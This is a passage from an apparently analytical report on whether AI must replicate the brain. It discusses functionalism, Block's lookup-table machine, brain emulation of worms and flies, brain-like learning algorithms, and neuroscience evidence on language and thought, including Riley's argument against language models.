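If a theory proposed four equally important mechanisms and a program implemented three of them, S would be 0.75 and the ratio about 0.33. A program with none of them would have a ratio of 100. Donvito and Lieto treat any ratio below 1 as structurally plausible. However, the ratio is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and Donvito and Lieto had to draw on two because psychologists do not agree on one.

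### Functions that do not depend on the material

The best-known philosophical argument for functional replication comes from Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that a mental state is defined by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. A turnstile has simpler states that can be defined the same way. When it is locked, pushing it does nothing, but a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. A turnstile could have these two states whether its mechanism was steel or electronic.

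Putnam applied the idea to pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were one specific physical state, all these animals would have to be capable of that state, which he thought very unlikely. He concluded that pain is a functional state that different kinds of body can have. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the general thesis that physically different systems can carry out the same mental function.

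If Putnam is right, lacking nerve cells does not by itself rule out intelligence in a machine. It would still take much more to show that any particular machine has the functions of a mind. The animals in his example all have nerve cells, and nobody has written out the roles of human mental states the way we can for the states of a turnstile.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised another difficulty in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one work in the same way, so he would not count them as two ways of performing a function. A corkscrew with levers and one that you pull straight out work differently, but they have little in common except that they remove corks. If the same is true of minds, a machine that works differently from us may have little in common with us beyond the functions we have tested. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories fit this view.

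Putnam's theory requires both correct outputs and internal states with the right roles. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two standards that a computer model of thought might meet. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. One program could find 17 × 24 by adding 24 seventeen times, and another by adding 340 and 68. These programs are only weakly equivalent, and an experimenter could tell by timing them, without looking inside. For 1,700 × 24, the first program needs a hundred times as many additions, while the second takes barely longer. Pylyshyn wanted psychologists to compare programs with people by their response times and errors.

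Da Pelo and colleagues think AI researchers often mistake weak equivalence for strong equivalence. Their main example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. But they had trained it to match human choices, so the match is weak evidence that it makes choices the way people do. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the experiments instead of training them on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. This shows that models can reach this level of agreement in more than one way, but it doesn't establish how Centaur works.

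*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) applies a similar distinction to AGI. Functional AGI would replicate the functions of the human brain over a wide range of tasks, up to the level of knowledgeable people. Structural AGI would replicate the brain's structure, or use an equivalent architecture, so that it could acquire its own knowledge and develop its abilities up to the human level. Donoso expects functional AGI to be easier. The definition of structural AGI combines a brain-like architecture with the ability to acquire its own knowledge, but the two may not go together, because a system could replicate the function of learning with an architecture nothing like the brain's.

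### Birds and aircraft

People who doubt that AI has to copy the brain often point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Da Pelo and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that an LLM does not explain how people think, just as an airliner does not explain how birds fly. This is no objection to the first argument, since an airliner can fly without explaining how birds do.

The comparison shows that evolution's solution to a problem need not be the only one. However, the pioneers of aviation did learn from birds. Otto Lilienthal measured the wings of storks before he built his gliders, and the Wright brothers steered by twisting their aircraft's wings, partly because Wilbur had watched buzzards do something similar. Bird and aircraft wings both produce lift by pushing air downwards. Engineers kept that principle and discarded the feathers and muscles, so the example of flight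 supports copying the brain's principles in a new material at least as well as it supports ignoring the brain. Aerodynamics identifies the principles that matter for flight, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence, and engineers cannot say in advance which features of the brain can be discarded.

People also rarely dispute what counts as flying. A machine that takes off in London and lands in New York has flown, whereas people can watch a machine prove a theorem and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. But "as good as a bird" is as ambiguous as "human-level". An airliner is faster than any bird and carries far more, but it cannot land on a branch or gather its own fuel in flight, as a swift does by catching insects.

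Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a reason to think that language is unlike flight. An aircraft flies whatever anyone thinks of it, but Fenoglio argues that whether a statement counts as correct or justified depends on a practice in which people challenge each other's statements and answer for their own. An LLM makes no commitments and suffers no consequences if it is wrong, so in his view its words get that status only from the human side of the conversation. He says this would be true however capable the models became. His argument is therefore about meaning and responsibility, and it doesn't imply any limit on the tasks a machine can perform.

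### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse perfectly without thinking. It is the best-known version of the lookup table that Tim Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues. Programmers would write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and the machine would store them all. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

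The machine would seem as intelligent as the programmers who thought of the replies, but it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether a system is intelligent depends on both its answers and how it produces them.

This is an objection to behaviourism, the view that intelligence is nothing more than the right behaviour. It does not refute Putnam's kind of functionalism, which requires internal states with the right roles, because the machine lacks them. In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, for example, Zhao (2026) is explicitly a functionalist but denies that a lookup table has any cognitive structure. Zhao wants a system to handle new inputs and to have internal representations that correspond to those of the person it replicates. If the person regards two options as similar, the system should represent them as similar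 too.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible exchanges of 1,000 tokens, about 750 English words, is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^{4.699})^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains some 10^80 atoms. If each entry took one atom, the table would need all of them to cover exchanges of 17 tokens, or about a dozen words. Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but the table would still be far too large without them. Even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2^1,000, or about 10^301, possible exchanges of 1,000 tokens.

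Block knew that his machine was physically impossible, but he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a machine that could exist in principle is enough for that. Size matters more when judging real machines. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot store a separate answer for every conversation. It has to compress what it learns into regularities that apply to many conversations and generalise from them to new ones. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued along these lines that a long enough Turing test is good evidence of intelligence if we can assume that the machine fits in the universe.

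The need to compress rules out Block's mechanism but leaves many others. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, while a program of a few lines can calculate any of these products. That program might multiply digit by digit, as children learn to, or use one of several faster methods that children don't learn. A machine that holds a good conversation must likewise use some compact method, which may or may not resemble a person's. It may also have memorised common cases and generalised only about the rest, so a test still needs problems that are new to the machine.

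### How to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation is the most thorough kind of mechanistic replication that researchers are pursuing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail, and uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is an LLM trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary does not mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the event, or report that it could not.

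Making an emulation takes six steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Researchers first record as much activity as they can from the living animal, because later steps need it. After death, they fix the tissue with chemicals.
2. Scan it. They usually cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope.
3. Trace the neurons. Software follows each cell from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
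4. Assign parameters. Each neuron and synapse in the model needs numbers for properties such as its strength and speed. These come from recordings, molecular labels or guesswork.
5. Simulate. A computer repeatedly updates the state of every neuron, ideally while the model controls a virtual body and receives signals from it.
6. Validate. Researchers compare the model with behaviour and recordings that they did not use to build it, and with what happens in the animal when they switch particular neurons on or off.

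Tracing used to be the most expensive step. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the 70 million or so neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion of a human $8.6 trillion. The actual cost might currently be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a whole human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes.

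Recording a brain's activity may prove harder than scanning its structure, because researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue but have to record a living brain while it is working. By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best coverage was about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae, half the nervous system in worms and 1% of the brain in mice. For large brains, modellers will have to infer what each neuron does from its shape and molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as unsolved.

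The table combines their account with the fly results of 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple responses to the surroundings |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Parts of feeding, grooming, walking and vision |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way in 2025 | Some eye movements and responses to moving patterns |
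| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Activity at nearly human scale, without real wiring |

### A complete map of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. Their map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

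The worm's wiring has long been known, yet nobody has fully emulated the worm, which suggests that wiring is not enough. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that crawls but, unlike real worms, does not learn or navigate by chemicals and temperature. BAAIWorm, from 2024, combines a nervous system, a body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

The same wiring can compute different things, depending on a neuron's threshold and on whether its incoming synapses excite or inhibit it. Suppose neuron C receives three synapses from neuron A and two from neuron B. Each synapse adds one unit of input when active, and C fires when the total reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 4, C fires only when A and B are both active. If it is 2, either of them is enough. If the threshold is 2 but B's synapses are inhibitory, each subtracting one unit, C fires only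 when A is active and B is not.

Real neurons differ in many more ways, and they also communicate outside the connections on the map. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells with no synapse from the neuron that released them. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, largely because of these molecules. The worm's connections also vary between genetically identical individuals and change as it learns.

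### Simulated flies

In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A map of a female fly's brain appeared in 2024, but the new map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace signals from the brain towards the muscles.

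Simple models based on the fly's wiring work surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one that treats each neuron as a leaky container. Input from other neurons raises its voltage, which otherwise drains back to a resting level. At a threshold the neuron fires and its voltage resets. In simplified form, the voltage V of neuron i follows

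$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + k \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here s_j(t) stands for the spikes arriving from neuron j, and A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage decays. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model has the same threshold and time constant, and the researchers adjusted the single strength constant k by trial and error. Even so, the model reproduced parts of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits.

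Mineault says this worked because fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring determines much of what they do. For example, the neurons that work as the fly's compass are physically arranged in a ring. The mammalian cortex relies much more on learning, so a similar shortcut may not work for a mouse.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious. The team connected the model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events such as contact with sugar into activity in sensory neurons, and reads signals from a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain. Separate controllers, which had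 learned to imitate walking flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The model of the visual system has so little influence on behaviour that the team calls its activity "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that such a video proves little. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports, the group attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, used reinforcement learning to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and got the fly to walk. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might do as well in Eon's setup. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's fly was not a full copy. The demonstrations that followed the male connectome have the same weakness.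 Mineault describes one in which a fly brain appeared to play the video game *Beat Saber*, but its author said the system had overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

A stronger test compares activity inside the model with activity inside a fly. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that Mason McGill of Janelia presented in November. His team linked each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the matching sensory neurons. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in live flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards made it turn. This is much better evidence than the walking alone, although a comparison with randomly wired networks would make it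 more convincing.

Copying larger brains is much further off. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is only about 0.2% of the brain. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons by late 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. LLMs can prove theorems even though their wiring is not copied from any animal's brain, so engineers evidently did not need a brain's circuits for that.

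### Copying the learning algorithm

Some researchers think AI must copy one part of the brain's mechanism, the way it learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, set out a version of this view in 2022 in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He argues that large parts of the brain, including the cortex, start with little useful knowledge and learn nearly everything within a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which mostly do not learn this way, supply innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. Engineers who understood the learning algorithm could run it on ordinary chips without copying any neurons, just as two computers with different processors can run the same program.

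This would be mechanistic replication only down to the level of the algorithm. It should also be easier than emulating an adult brain, because a learning algorithm can be far simpler than what it learns. The size of the human genome supports this. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 connections would take more than 10,000 times as much, so the genome cannot specify each connection. It has to encode compact rules for growing and adjusting them.

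Those rules need not be a general method of learning, though. The fly's genes also build a brain from compact rules, but much of the fly's behaviour is innate rather than learned. People may also depend on many specialised rules, in which case engineers would have to recover more than one algorithm.

*Position* (2026), which argues that memory based on the hippocampus is essential for AGI, also proposes copying a mechanism without its material. The hippocampus is a brain structure that people need to form lasting memories of events. The paper argues that the brain is the only natural system known to have the higher mental functions expected of AGI, so its design is promising to adapt. As evidence that such transfers work, it cites robots and virtual agents that behave like worms or flies when researchers give them the animals' wiring. Brunton's experiment weakens this evidence, because a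 worm's wiring could drive a fly's body once reinforcement learning had trained the link between them.

Donoso proposes copying less of the brain, by keeping existing models and adding recordings of human brain activity to their training data. Brain activity produces people's words and actions, so recordings could contain information, missing from their writing, about how they reached a decision. For example, a model could learn from both a person's rating of an answer and brain signals that reflect how much the person values it. But brain scans are noisy and expensive, and Donoso offers no experiment showing that the extra information would improve a large model.

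A general reply to all three is that the brain proves that one design works, but this does not mean that others fail. Current models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. As Donvito and Lieto note, critics have long argued that brains do not learn this way. Yet models trained with backpropagation have far surpassed most people in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most human players, so neither ability requires a brain-like learning algorithm.

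Byrnes's answer is that LLMs take most of their ideas from human writing, whereas people developed language, science and technology without such a body of writing to learn from. He thinks a system with the brain's learning algorithm could keep building up new knowledge on its own, which LLMs cannot do to the same extent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to maintain that LLMs produce nothing new, but it came from a model trained on much of the world's mathematics, working with a mathematician.

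Byrnes's view has the most support on lasting memory. Astra invented a useful notation but failed to build on it in later tasks, whereas people routinely build on what they have worked out. Developers are trying to fix this with files, summaries and other features of the harness. If these allow a model to accumulate expertise over months of work, the case for copying the hippocampus or the cortex will be much weaker. If they fail and a brain-based method running on chips succeeds, Byrnes will have been right about the algorithm.

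## Language and thought in the human brain

Neuroscientists have found that adults can reason well after losing almost all of their language, even though many people experience their own thinking as a stream of words. If people did think in language, a machine that fully reproduced language would also have to reproduce thinking. Some critics of LLMs conclude from the finding that a language model can't become intelligent. That conclusion also depends on what a machine can learn from text, which studies of the human brain do not measure.

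### How researchers find the language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds. Most of the brain is active all the time, so researchers look for areas that respond more to one task than to a similar one. To find the language network, they have volunteers read sentences and then strings of nonsense words such as "u blunker". Both tasks involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar.

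*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* notes that many studies using comparisons of this kind have found the same areas. These areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, both when people understand it and when they produce it. In most people they lie in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. Their exact position varies, so researchers locate them in each volunteer before measuring how they respond to other tasks, to avoid confusing the language network with neighbouring areas.

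One neighbour is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult problem-solving. Researchers can find it by comparing brain activity during a hard memory task, such as keeping track of eight squares in a grid, with activity during an easy one, such as keeping track of four.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed two decades of this research in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a perspective article in Nature. They report that the language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, hold items in memory, work out what somebody else believes, or read computer code, even though code has its own words and grammar.

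### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Brain damage provides better evidence than brain scans of which areas a task requires, because a scan can show only which areas are active during the task. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around, and understand what another person was thinking.

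These patients might still be able to reason simply because language is the more demanding ability, so moderate damage affects it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which some patients lose one ability but keep the other, and other patients show the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

Fedorenko and colleagues find the opposite pattern in people who speak and understand normally but reason poorly after a brain injury. They also cite Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, in which they consider language close to typical despite intellectual disability. Down syndrome is a questionable example because many people with it struggle with grammar. The patients with brain injuries are better evidence that fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning.

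Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features of an efficient code for communication. Common words tend to be short, and grammar tends to keep related words close together. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that ambiguity makes language poorly suited to communication, but Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful because it lets speakers reuse short words, whose meaning listeners can usually work out from context. This is good evidence that languages suit communication, but they could also suit thought. The evidence from patients and brain scans bears more directly on whether people need language to think.

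### Kean's experiments on logic

Logic seemed a likely exception because arguments, like sentences, combine smaller parts according to rules. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* by scanning the brains of healthy adults and giving puzzles to two people with severe aphasia.

The team scanned 29 healthy adults. Seventeen of them had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, one rule turned 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 and would turn 8, 6, 3 into 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked the volunteers to apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages let the team distinguish finding a rule from following it. The same 17 people also picked the odd one out from sets of geometric patterns, some hard and some easy.

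Twenty-three volunteers judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. One easy argument gave the rule that if a block is large, it is not yellow, then stated that the block was large and concluded that it was not yellow. The hard version kept the rule but stated that the block was yellow and concluded that it was not large. The wording is almost the same, but the hard version requires reasoning backwards. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, such as "If the tep is ag".

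The table gives the extra response in the language network as a percentage change in the fMRI signal. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | Extra response in the multiple-demand network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and nonsense words | 1.55 (p < 0.0001) | – |
| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.26 (p = 0.02) | Yes |
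| Hard and easy patterns | 0.15 (p = 0.12) | Yes |
| Hard and easy arguments | −0.04 (p = 0.71) | No |

The language network responded strongly to all the written arguments, since the volunteers had to read them, but its response did not increase when the logic got harder. Activity did increase in other frontal and parietal areas, which were outside both the language network and the multiple-demand network. Human reasoning therefore seems to use several systems, depending on the problem.

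Finding a rule produced a small but statistically significant response in the language network. This response was about a sixth as large as the effect of reading sentences, and the network was no more active during rule-finding than when people read nonsense words. Some volunteers may have been talking to themselves silently. The scans don't show whether this helped them, but the patients' results suggest that they could have found the rules without it.

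The two patients, S.A. and G.S., were 78 and 50 years old. Both had lost much of their language in their forties after extensive damage to the left hemisphere. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only word order shows who splashed whom.

S.A. nevertheless found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing geometric patterns, S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language*, the patients could use gestures or a sketch to communicate the rules they had found.

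Two patients are enough to show that a person can reason this well without working grammar, but not how common this is. Kean and colleagues studied so few because aphasia this severe is rare, and patients with milder aphasia might have been using their remaining language. The patients could not do the written arguments, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the healthy volunteers. Both patients had also used language for more than 40 years before losing it, so their results do not show that a person could learn to reason without it.

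### Evidence that language helps people think

Other researchers have found a closer connection between language and reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests, including Raven's Matrices, which involves completing patterns much like those that S.A. and G.S. completed so well. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas that serve different functions. The correlation could therefore arise whether or not reasoning requires language, but the two patients' high scores are hard to explain if it does.

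Some brain imaging also seems to link deduction with language. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined results from 38 articles and found activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region long associated with language. But language areas there lie close to areas with other functions, and combining locations from many people's brains can make them hard to tell apart. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, link deduction to the right frontal lobe, whereas most people's language network is on the left.

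Researchers also give people a verbal task, such as repeating words, while they try to solve a problem. If people do worse, they may have been using words to solve it. Kean and colleagues object that any second task is distracting, so researchers also need to test an equally difficult task without words. Repeating syllables also occupies the brain's speech areas, which are separate from the language network. Kean and colleagues accept that language might contribute too briefly for fMRI to detect.

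In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Jeffrey Watumull defends the stronger view that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He bases this on aesthetics and Chomsky's linguistic theory. A defender of this view could say that S.A. and G.S. had kept some deeper system for combining ideas and had lost only the ability to put them into words. But then "language" would no longer mean the words and sentences that an LLM learns from.

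The best evidence for an effect of language on thought comes from development. Teaching young children a word for "same", or calling the larger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby", can help them solve problems about relations between objects. Growing up without language has more serious effects. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language may go for years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that this harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they point out that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about causes, and acquire a sophisticated knowledge of the world.

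Two studies of deaf people in Nicaragua suggest that language may help people reason about exact numbers and other people's beliefs. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adults who communicated with gestures they had invented themselves and had no words for counting. They held jobs and used money, but when shown more than three objects, they could not reliably produce a group with the same number. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on adults who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which had few signs for mental states. At first these adults did poorly on tests of understanding that someone else could hold a false belief. Two years later they had learned more signs for mental states and did much better. The samples were small, and meeting other signers may have helped the adults in the second study in ways that had little to do with vocabulary.

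These findings are consistent with the Kean study, because a person might need language to acquire a concept but still be able to use it after losing language. The findings also matter for machines, because they suggest that people can use language to pass ways of thinking on to others who lack them.

### How closely language models resemble the language network

To compare an LLM with the brain, neuroscientists usually give the same sentences to the model and to people in a scanner. Inside the LLM, a long list of numbers represents each sentence. Researchers look for weights that turn these numbers into a prediction of the brain's response:

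$$\hat{y}_s = b + \sum_i w_i\, x_{s,i}$$

Here x_{s,i} is the i-th number for sentence s, ŷ_s is the predicted response in one part of the brain, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights w using some of the sentences and test the predictions on the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is called the brain score.

LLMs do well on this measure in other languages as well as English. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) tested 20 multilingual models in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*. They first used scans of 24 people who had each listened to a passage in one of 12 languages. Weights fitted to 11 of the languages also predicted responses to the twelfth, even when it belonged to a different language family. The team then scanned 27 speakers of nine more languages, and weights fitted to earlier data,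 including scans of people reading English, also predicted their responses.

Word length, word frequency and similarities in grammar or sound did not explain these results, so de Varda and colleagues think the shared element is meaning. The study included only two or three speakers of each language, so it is better evidence of something common to many languages than of how any one of them works. Veerakone (2026), in *Many languages, one common neural code*, reports that Nature Neuroscience published the full paper in November 2026.

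The brain and LLMs also appear to process language in a similar order. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which people listened to a story, and their later brain responses matched an LLM's deeper layers, which come later in its calculation. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that this match in timing improved when the model received more of the preceding text.

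However, a high brain score does not show that an LLM and a brain work in the same way. If longer sentences produce stronger brain responses, any system that tracks sentence length will predict those responses fairly well. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that on one widely used set of scans, sentence length, sentence position and word meanings taken without context explained most of the score. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also concludes that brain scores reveal little about whether LLMs and brains compute in the same way.

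The similarity between language models and the brain may still be related to linguistic ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. Tests on more than 200 tasks found that these models had weaker linguistic ability, especially in grammar and meaning. The extra training may have harmed the models in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the similarity itself matters.

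The resemblance also seems to cover only part of what an LLM learns. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who compared the language network with LLMs at different stages of training. The match depended mainly on how well the models had learned the formal rules of language, and less on their world knowledge or reasoning. So if an LLM can reason, its similarity to the language network probably doesn't explain why.

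### Who did what to whom

Ordinary text makes it hard to tell whether an LLM matches the brain's response to the structure of a sentence or only to its words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences to separate the two in *When word order matters* (eLife, 2025, revised May 2026). One was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping "cameraman" and "director" changes the meaning while keeping the same words.

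Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar the representations were in various computer models. A good model of the brain should have similar representations for the pairs that produce similar brain activity. Another 502 people rated how close the sentences were in meaning. The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs whose sentences shared most of their words.

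| System | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers (the type of network used in LLMs), averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Diagram of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role, such as who acted | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, when asked to rate the pairs | – | 0.838 |

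The transformers matched the brain better than a system that ignored word order, but worse than the two systems that explicitly represented each sentence's structure. The transformers' representations of sentences with swapped roles tended to be too similar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result for four LLMs, whose internal representations reflected a sentence's grammatical form more than who did what to whom.

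LLMs do seem able to tell who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to compare the sentences, its answers were closer to people's ratings than any other system's. The system that best matched the brain also used GPT-4 to identify each word's role. Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers represent roles, but think they do not combine them with word meanings as the brain does.

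The correlations with brain activity are also small, and the correlation for people's own ratings was almost zero. Those people understood the sentences, so a poor match with these scans can't be a sign of poor understanding. The study is evidence that LLMs and brains use different mechanisms, but it doesn't show how well an LLM performs the function.

### Riley's argument against language models

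In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used the research on language and thought to argue in The Verge that the AI industry was making a "large language mistake". His argument has roughly this form:

1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
2. LLMs are models of language, built by finding statistical relations between pieces of text.
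3. A model of language reproduces the communicative function of language, but not the separate process of thinking.
4. Therefore, making models of language larger and better will not produce intelligence that matches or exceeds ours.

Riley is sometimes more cautious about the conclusion. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* quotes him as writing only that we have "little reason to believe" that better modelling of language will achieve this. But he also describes LLMs as "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language", and says they will remain so however many data centres companies build.

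The first premise is well supported for adults. The second is a fair description of pretraining but omits the reinforcement learning that leading models were already receiving in 2025. The main problem is that the third does not follow from the other two, because the first is about how a human brain divides up its work and the third is about what a different kind of system can learn.

During training, an LLM might encounter a passage similar to Kean's written arguments: "If a parcel is heavy, it isn't red. This parcel is red, so it". To predict the next words reliably in such passages, with unfamiliar objects and properties, it has to work out what logically follows. People use one brain network to read the sentences and another to handle the logic, but the LLM's training program adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is poor, whether the error is in the grammar or the logic.

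People write down the results of their thinking, and often the steps as well, so text contains a lot of information about thought even if nobody thinks in words. rollofthedice2 makes this point against Riley in *The Larger Language Mistake*. Two systems can be separate in the brain while one carries information about the other. Riley's main scientific source supports this reply, since Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought and is a powerful way to pass on knowledge.

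The same reasoning would fail for vision. People who lose their sight can still think about how objects move, so this kind of thought does not depend on seeing. But this doesn't mean that a machine trained only on video could never learn how objects move.

Riley also points out that a person who loses language can still think, whereas an LLM without language has nothing left. This is true, but it is a reason not to use the human brain as a guide, because, as Agüera y Arcas holds, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in LLMs.

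The other half of the double dissociation supports Riley better. Some people speak fluently but reason badly, so a machine's fluency is weak evidence that it can think. Kean and colleagues mention findings that language models struggled with formal logic but did much better when they translated problems into logical notation for a separate program to solve. This was a good reason to doubt that fluent chatbots could reason, and to test their reasoning directly.

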